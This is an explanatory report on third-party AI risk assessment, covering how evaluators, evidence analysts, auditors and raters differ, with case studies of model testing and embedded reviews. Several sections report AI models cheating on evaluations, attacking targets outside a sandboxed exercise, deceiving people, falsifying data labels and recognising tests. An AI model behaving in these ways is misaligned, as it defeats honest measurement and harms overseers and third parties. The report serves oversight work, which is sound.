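# Third-party AI risk assessment: what auditors, evaluators and evidence analysts do, and for whom

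## Two different jobs: producing evidence and judging it

In third-party AI risk assessment, people outside an AI company study how dangerous its models are. The companies are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal, sorts the dangers into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as for cyberattacks; unintended model behaviour; theft of a model or its users' data; and harms from how people relate to AI systems, such as emotional dependence. A few private organisations do most of the specialised work, among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Government bodies also do some, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

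The developer holds nearly all the evidence about its model, but it also wants to release the model, which is a reason to involve outsiders rather than rely on the developer's word. Its staff know how they trained the model, what their internal tests found and what went wrong when colleagues used it, and they publish only part of this. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest: a company that competes on capability and speed also decides when its own system is too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without bad faith, people in close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings.

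Developers concede much of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote in a technical report that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Companies have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their self-assessment, so these statements are some evidence that the weaknesses are real. Outside testing also has a modest record of success. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems when testing models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

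Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives a few outsiders deep access and expects evidence and reasoned conclusions in return. Few people have both access and credibility, since insiders lack credibility and most outsiders lack access.

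People who certify products classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessment is done by the product's maker, such as the developer's own tests in a system card, the document that describes a new model's properties and risks. A second-party assessment is done by a user or prospective buyer, such as a bank trying out a model before letting customers talk to it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who neither makes the product nor has a user's interest in it. Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed each other's systems, and each is both an outsider to the other and a direct competitor. Third-party assessors can also be paid. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though it says that no payment depends on the result.

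### Fact generation and evidence analysis

The term "third-party" specifies who does an assessment, but not what the work involves. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that people routinely conflate two activities. *Fact generation* means finding out something new about a model or a company, for example by running a test or trying to break a safeguard. *Evidence analysis* means working out what a body of facts implies about risk, whoever found the facts.

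Shlegeris's examples of fact generation in the post are the tests that METR and the UK institute run for dangerous capabilities, and penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break into a company's systems. This uncovers weaknesses that nobody had known about. The post's examples of evidence analysis are METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and public scorecards such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A reviewer may find no new facts and show only that the facts in a report are too weak to support its conclusion.

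Behind this lies a picture of the evidence as a tree. At the top stands a conclusion about risk, which rests on several broad claims, each of which rests on narrower ones, and so on down to single facts such as a test score or an entry in a log. Somebody judging the conclusion works near the top, several steps away from the person who ran the test. Shlegeris also suspects that in the period when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts, with the developer reporting the rest. If so, an analyst will spend most of the time on the developer's facts, and skill at testing models will help less than one might think. (Shlegeris even doubts that one organisation should do both jobs.)

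The forecast about who will supply the facts is the least secure part of this, because Shlegeris offers it as a suspicion and gives little argument for it. But a case from 2025, in which OpenAI produced all the experimental results and outside assessors judged them, shows how it could come true. OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone would be able to download, and wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make it by training it further. Finding out took large experiments that few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment or skill to run, so OpenAI asked the assessors to examine its methods and results instead of repeating them. Over several weeks, it shared records of test runs and details of its training approach. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected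 the others.

OpenAI calls that a methodology review. It distinguishes this from independent evaluations, in which outside teams use their own methods, and from expert probing, in which specialists try a model on tasks from their field and score how much it would help a novice. Independent evaluations and expert probing generate facts, while a methodology review is evidence analysis. OpenAI thus made much the same distinction in sorting its own contracts as Shlegeris did.

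The two jobs partly overlap. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it had handled the results. Producing such a measurement takes judgement, because somebody must decide what counts as a success. Judging evidence can also involve gathering more of it. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. The jobs differ in whether the assessor is ultimately responsible for a finding or for an inference drawn from the evidence.

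Shlegeris also distinguishes *producing* a risk assessment from *reviewing* someone else's. Anthropic had written a risk report, which is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how large a risk its models pose. METR judged that argument, so it was a reviewer. The AI Safety Index doesn't start from a developer's report. It collects available information about several companies and grades them itself, so it is a producer, even though it too analyses evidence and runs no tests for the purpose. In Shlegeris's table every project that only generates facts counts as a producer, so the distinction matters mainly among evidence analysts. It matters a good deal there because a reviewer starts from the dangers the developer chose and has to notice whatever the developer left out. A producer can choose which dangers to assess, but often has far less evidence about them.

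### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

Other writers divide the same territory along different lines. Brundage and colleagues offer the most careful set of definitions:

- *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for the computing power that went into training a model.
- *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them.
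- *Assessment* is the general term, for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. It may be rigorous or informal, and may use public or non-public information.
- An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

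*Frontier AI auditing*, which they advocate, is narrower still. Third parties both verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

Under these definitions, verification starts from a particular claim, while evaluation can start from an open question. Shlegeris's distinction is about what the assessor contributes, so both verification and evaluation can involve producing evidence or judging it. An outsider who inspects computing records to confirm a training figure is verifying by producing evidence. One who reads the developer's test results and decides that they do not support a stated claim is verifying by judging evidence. Evaluation likewise includes both running a model through a set of hacking tasks and interpreting results that somebody else obtained. An audit on their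 definition can therefore include both of Shlegeris's jobs, and their larger vision of frontier AI auditing plainly calls for both.

Shlegeris finds it odd that people so often merge the two jobs, and cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. He seems to me too quick to dismiss a precedent that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

It leaves out financial auditing, where one firm checks particular figures, examines the company's internal controls and then gives an overall opinion. Brundage and colleagues deliberately combine the two jobs. As a result, a reader can't tell from the word "audited" which facts an outsider checked, and they propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to fix this.

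Even the paper uses its own terms inconsistently. An appendix describes current outside work as mainly "assessment" and not verification, although verification is one form of assessment under the paper's definitions.

Other sources differ more in how they use these terms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks on the technology alone and "assurance" for checks on both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive to its authors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in general risk management, "risk analysis" means gathering information and working out how likely and how severe a harm is, while "risk evaluation" means deciding whether the risk is acceptable under criteria fixed beforehand. So when an AI researcher says "evaluation", usually meaning a test, a risk manager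 may expect a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Miranda Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, observed that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for entirely different activities, which is especially confusing for policymakers.

Narrower job titles help distinguish these jobs. An evaluator mainly produces evidence, usually by testing models or safeguards. An evidence analyst mainly judges what existing evidence shows. An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion. A rater grades and compares developers, mostly from public information.

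### One organisation, several roles

These titles describe kinds of work, and an organisation may do several of them. METR is the best example. After its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people took it for the companies' auditor. In May 2024 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had audited neither model. The work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release.

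The Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR grew, also lacked the access it needed to evaluate GPT-4 properly. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the Center could not train it further and never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested, including the capacity to handle longer inputs.

Since 2024, METR has taken on most of the jobs in the field. It acted as an evaluator when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and as an evidence analyst in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on AI systems automating research in an Anthropic risk report. It did both for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's home page also lists an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing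 models.

Outsiders also label this work inconsistently. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own risk assessors. CNA called METR an evaluator in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, while Infobae wrote that it would audit the models. METR called its 2025 work on the sabotage report an external review, and Shlegeris classes it as evidence analysis by a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues count the same work among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale, a page after saying that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. None of them disputes what METR did. Anyone deciding how far to trust an assessment will learn more from what the assessor saw and checked than from what the assessment is called.

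### Ten facts behind one conclusion

An invented example shows what each role can contribute. A developer publishes a risk report concluding that its model poses low risk. The conclusion rests on ten facts. Outsiders established two of them, and the developer reported the other eight.

1. The model fails the hardest tasks in an outside test of hacking skill.
2. Outside specialists spent two weeks trying to get instructions for making weapons out of the model, and failed.
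3. The version that the outsiders tested is the version on sale.
4. The model does not hold back on tests when it could do better.
5. Training never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning.
6. In internal trials the model did not sabotage its assigned work.
7. A monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning catches 95 of every 100 planted violations.
8. Three months of use inside the company produced no serious incident.
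9. No single employee can copy the model's weights.
10. The company is running no more capable model internally.

The evaluators can vouch for facts 1 and 2 under the conditions of their tests, but not for "low risk". Even those two facts depend on the developer's facts, 3 and 4. If fact 3 is false, the evaluators tested the wrong model, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4. If fact 4 is false, a low score on the hacking test is weak evidence of what the model can do. A more patient team might also have succeeded where the specialists in fact 2 failed, because the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

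An evidence analyst can vouch for the step from the ten facts to the conclusion by tracing how the facts depend on each other. Fact 8 is reassuring only if the monitoring in fact 7 would have caught an incident, and fact 7 depends on fact 5, because a monitor that reads reasoning is of little use against a model that has learned to disguise it. The analyst may also spot a missing eleventh fact. But the resulting opinion is only that the risk is low *if* these ten things are true, so the analyst's confidence can depend heavily on facts that the analyst never checked. If each of the eight reported facts independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. At 99% each, it is about 92%. These figures are only illustrative, because a careless or dishonest developer would probably get several facts wrong at once, and the conclusion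 might still hold if one fact were false.

An auditor needs a standard to check against. Suppose the developer's published safety framework, its rules for managing dangerous models, requires a monitor that catches at least 90 of every 100 planted violations and approval from two people for any copying of weights. The auditor could vouch for facts 7 and 9, and for the company's compliance with those two rules, after inspecting records and repeating some checks. Outsiders would then vouch for four facts instead of two. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which judge whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. An auditor who has checked only compliance has no basis for an opinion on adequacy, including whether 90 in 100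 is strict enough.

The proportions are invented, but assessors do depend on the developer for evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the evidence included material from an earlier review: a version of a report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The developer supplied all of it. METR tries to mark where such non-public evidence shaped its conclusions, so readers can at least see where they have to trust the developer. A rater would usually see only what the developer chose to publish about the ten facts, which is less than any of these assessors would see.

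| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Access to a model or its safeguards, sometimes to staff and records | New facts, with the conditions under which they hold | What does the model do, or what happened? |
| Evidence analyst | The developer's risk report, its supporting evidence and any outside findings | A reasoned judgement of the conclusion | Do these facts show that the risk is as low as the developer says? |
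| Auditor | A stated standard, and the claims, practices and records to compare with it | An opinion on accuracy or compliance | Is the claim true, or does the company meet the standard? |
| Rater | Mostly public information about several developers | Grades and comparisons | Which developers appear to manage risk better? |

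## Evaluators who test models

An outside test of a model starts from a threat, such as a criminal using the model to break into a company's network. Evaluators can't safely test that directly, so they build tasks that stand in for it, get access to the model, try to draw out its best performance, score the result and infer something about risk. Readers mostly see the score, but the other steps involve much of the judgement.

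### From a threat to a score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skill with 95 narrow exercises, at four levels of difficulty, on skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. It also runs simulated networks in which an attacker has to combine many skills. One of these imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, passed 71.4% of the expert-level exercises on average and completed the whole intrusion in two of ten attempts.

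Short exercises are easy to repeat, but they don't closely resemble the threat. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, raises the possibility that hacking puzzles measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out an attack, and that questions about pathogens measure general knowledge of microbiology. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The simulated intrusion is closer to the threat, but it was attempted only ten times, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

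Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by giving it suitable tools, good instructions and enough computing time. They do this because a model that fails a task in one set-up may succeed in another, which would prove that it can do the task. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computation an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

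The last step is to judge risk from a model's score, which usually requires a comparison with people. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, compares their scores with those of PhD-level experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine percentage points, to 68%, on a test of niche facts that only a handful of specialists know.

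That does not mean a novice with the model could do what an expert can. SecureBio's own biologists also worked with the model by hand and found two things that a knowledge test alone would not have shown. The model gave even experts meaningful help on work that could be misused, but it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

### Three measurements of one model

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR gave it the usual set of software tasks.

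METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were checking. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then had to decide what to do with the attempts that involved cheating.

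| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. None of the three treatments is simply correct. A model that breaks into the answer key has shown a real and worrying skill, but not the one the task was meant to measure. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

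METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and had not reached the most serious level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rested more on OpenAI's measurements than on METR's own.

METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Both sides understood informally that this review was for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

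### Tests of behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while other tests measure what it tends to do when it has an opportunity and some reason to misbehave. Outside evaluators ran two tests of the second kind on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and OpenAI included summaries of both in the system card.

AISI built its test after models attacked real open-source projects by inserting malicious code into software that other people build on. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so no real system was in danger. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods across the test included inventing identities to deceive software developers and making honest contributions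 to a project to build trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra's reasoning text is evidence against the charitable reading that the model misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. AISI checked a subset of runs that it had chosen as more likely to produce such attacks. In all of these runs, Astra considered what the exercise allowed, and it often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had recognised that they were automated.

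Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six test environments. One was a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, in which Astra had to label data. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction.

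Apollo declined to conclude that this apparent huge improvement from one model to the next was real. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in between two fifths and three fifths of the samples, depending on how long the model could reason. Apollo believed that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

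An evaluation's findings also depend on the scenario chosen. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, reports that in July 2026 Apollo had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The same model falsified labels in over a third of the runs reported in September. These findings are compatible, since falsifying labels in a simulated study is far less serious than catastrophic scheming, but someone who had read only the July summary would hardly have expected the September result.

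### What fifty clean runs prove

Suppose that an evaluator runs a scenario 50 times and the model never misbehaves. How often might it still misbehave? If each run is independent and the model fails with probability *p*, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

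If a model completes 50 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

If Astra falsifies labels in 0.17% of runs, as Apollo's results suggest, an evaluator who tried only 50 runs would have a 92% chance of seeing no false labels. Yet over a million similar tasks, the same rate would produce about 1,700 falsifications. When the harm was explained, Apollo saw no falsifications in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the rate in such runs at 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. If the explanation had made no difference, Apollo should have seen around 34 falsifications, so the zero is strong evidence that the explanation changed what the model did.

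The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't in real tests. If the 50 runs cover five scenarios, ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the evaluator has only five independent observations, and the limit rises from 6% to 45%. Evaluators learn much more from varied scenarios than from repetitions, though varied scenarios take longer to write.

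The limit also applies only under the conditions of the test, and more runs don't change that. When AISI changed the wording of one instruction, the rate of attacks changed by a factor of thirty. If it had tested only the stricter wording, with 50 runs, it would probably have seen no attacks and could have reported a clean result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

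### What access changes

An evaluator with only the public version of a model tests the model together with its refusals, filters and usage limits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes the one before.

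| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to a version without refusals and to training checkpoints; reasoning text; filters switched off on request | Basic facts about training topics and the developer's own tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word of output | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
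| AL3 | The model's internal workings, which the evaluator can inspect and alter | Full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data | More than 20 business days |

A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a multi-step task with obvious potential for misuse. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, while the version without refusals did better than any model SecureBio had tested. Evaluators need both results because the first shows what an ordinary user would get, and the second shows what someone could get if they found a way around the refusals.

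Reasoning text helps explain a score. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. But reasoning text is becoming less dependable. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra has more control over what a reader would see. Astra could also solve much longer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra uses these abilities to escape monitoring.

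Training checkpoints are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. Comparing them can show when a behaviour appeared or went away. For example, if a model stops cheating just as it starts to mention tests more often, an evaluator has reason to doubt that training removed the cheating. The evaluator could not see this from the finished model alone, because it would look the same whether or not training had removed the cheating.

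Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs of deliberate underperformance that don't appear in its output. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test models with downloadable weights. AISI has tested several and found that two recent ones matched the hacking ability of private models released four to seven months earlier.

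The levels are a useful vocabulary, but a single number would leave out a good deal, especially about time. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators at AL1 as having minimal time, but they set the minimum for that level at 20 business days. Apollo had three days with Astra. It saw the model's reasoning text, which is part of the model access that AL1 requires, but it had far less time than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the different kinds of access can't fully replace one another. Better documents won't reveal a flaw that can only be found by inspecting the model's internals, and a large set of documents is little use to someone with a week to read it.

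Deeper access creates risks for developers. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's output may be able to work out its size and design, and a leaked record of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary precautions from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire, can probably manage these risks at AL2. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, which is a problem because the developer usually decides what is necessary.

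### Where outsiders add most

If a developer's staff spend a month attacking their own model's safeguards and report that they never got through, a reader can check almost nothing about the claim. They may have made a real effort for only a week, and people who want to release a model have a reason to stop early. Outside evaluators are especially valuable here if they want to break the safeguards. A team that builds its reputation by breaking safeguards gains nothing from a half-hearted attempt, so its failure is better evidence that the safeguards work. If the team succeeds, the developer can replay the attack and see the problem.

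In such tests, specialists try to obtain harmful help from a model despite its refusals and filters. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, considers this adversarial testing essential. It reports that safety training often changes a model only superficially, so the harmful abilities remain accessible. It also admits that expert teams may miss attacks that the public later discovers.

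A simpler test measures how a model responds to a fixed set of requests. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested whether the model could tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. The model refused 66% of the high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models, and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. These rates do not measure how well the safeguards would withstand a persistent attacker. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio said it had not tested this systematically and was uncertain about it.

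The case for outside evaluators is weaker when the developer has better tools and can report its results in a form that others can check. A developer can publish a benchmark score with the tasks, settings and full records of the runs, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Other experiments, such as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, require training equipment that few outsiders have. Buck Shlegeris expects outsiders to supply only a small share of the relevant facts, which seems sensible for facts like these.

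METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this. Under different scoring rules, a developer could honestly have published either 11 hours or 270 hours. Only someone who examined the runs could know how much the rule affected the number. So others can check a developer's score only if the developer also releases the runs.

A developer's commercial incentive to draw out a model's full ability also depends on the subject. High scores in programming help sell the model, while high scores on questions about dangerous biology mostly bring restrictions and delay. If outside evaluators can run only a few tests, they should probably focus on the subjects where the developer would most prefer a low score.

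Developers, according to the Forum, see outsiders as complementing internal teams, not replacing them. The Forum has a point, because internal teams know the systems best and outside methods vary in quality. But its report describes what its members choose to do, and lets them decide when an outside test is appropriate.

### Suspicion, haste and secrecy

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. When Apollo allowed Astra the most reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. In the extreme case where suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, only about 25 of 50 clean runs would provide useful evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate in runs where the model suspects nothing would be about 11% instead of 6%. That limit could be higher still, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo also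 reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI raised the possibility that Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, which would make the 60 attacks much weaker evidence of real danger. But AISI also noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing something they were not supposed to do. An attack made under that mistaken belief would still harm real victims.

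The obvious remedy is to disguise the test better, but this is difficult. AISI once placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and part of its recent research history. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using the real internet, but then any misbehaviour can have real effects. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine hacking test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what models can do.

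METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's crude misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that a conventional pre-release test cannot settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

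Short deadlines make all these problems harder. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. AISI also ran short of time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model during multi-step work.

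Evaluators who have only a few days mostly reuse the tests they have. They can't design new ones for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. With fewer scenarios and fewer runs, they are more likely to miss a rare failure. Longer testing has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases. But the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that testing is rushed simply because the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator can always withhold its verdict, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

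Evaluators also keep secrets. In Shlegeris's table of assessments, the capability tests by METR and AISI rest partly on facts that the assessor keeps private, chiefly the test items. One reason is that published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. AISI cautioned that its estimate of Astra's mathematical ability without written reasoning might be too high because of this. Another reason is that biology questions can themselves be hazardous.

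Because the test questions are confidential, a reader who sees a score of 68% cannot tell whether the questions test knowledge that would help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard that staff of METR and SecureBio helped to write, partly addresses this problem. It covers what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in their model reports: what the tests measure, how the testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. These disclosures let readers judge the design of a test without seeing its questions. Judging the questions themselves requires reading them, which a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality could do without making them public.

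## Investigators who work inside the company

Evaluators who reach a model over the internet can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer's staff use it for, or whether anyone reads the alarms it sets off. In an embedded assessment, the developer lets outsiders examine its internal systems and documents and talk to its staff, usually from a desk in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that these assessors should see as much as the developer's own risk assessors do, or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. (Jacob Charnock also led the proposal for three levels of access to models.)

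Older industries already have inspectors who work on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and an American slaughterhouse cannot kill an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present.

### What assessors can see from inside

Training records show what the developer rewarded. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in 8% of training episodes, a technical error had made rewards depend partly on what a model wrote in its private reasoning. A model trained like this may learn to write reasoning that earns a reward instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. One of the ten invented facts discussed earlier was that training had never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. A developer that had made an error like Anthropic's could sincerely report such a fact and be wrong. An evaluator with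 access only to the finished model would have had little chance of discovering the error.

The records also help assessors trace a behaviour through training, as checkpoints do. During one stage, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can also increase, then disappear if the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning.

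Internal use matters because developers often use their most capable models on their own code and experiments, with fewer restrictions than customers face. Some of these models are never sold, so no launch prompts an outside test. An assessor inside the company can check whether the company's monitoring covers them, while an outsider who sees only a summary figure can be wrongly reassured. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic escaped monitoring, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

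Assessors can use incident logs to learn what happened after an alarm. A monitor may flag something harmful, but a later filter may discard the warning before a person sees it. Many monitors review an agent's actions after they happen, so even a correct warning can come too late.

Staff are another source, because they know things that nobody wrote down, such as where everyday practice departs from official policy. Assessors can compare what employees tell them with the documents and ask follow-up questions when the two disagree. Staff are probably the most fragile source, since they may guard their words around an assessor or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the assessor can't read. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend checking systems, documents and conversations against one another.

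### The first assessments

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses.

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards in live use, but they have not verified this.

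The two pilots produced good results for little work. Together they took at most about nine weeks of one person's time, and both found faults that the companies' own security staff had missed. But the public learned little from the second pilot, because only OpenAI received the 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI removed from it.

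### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

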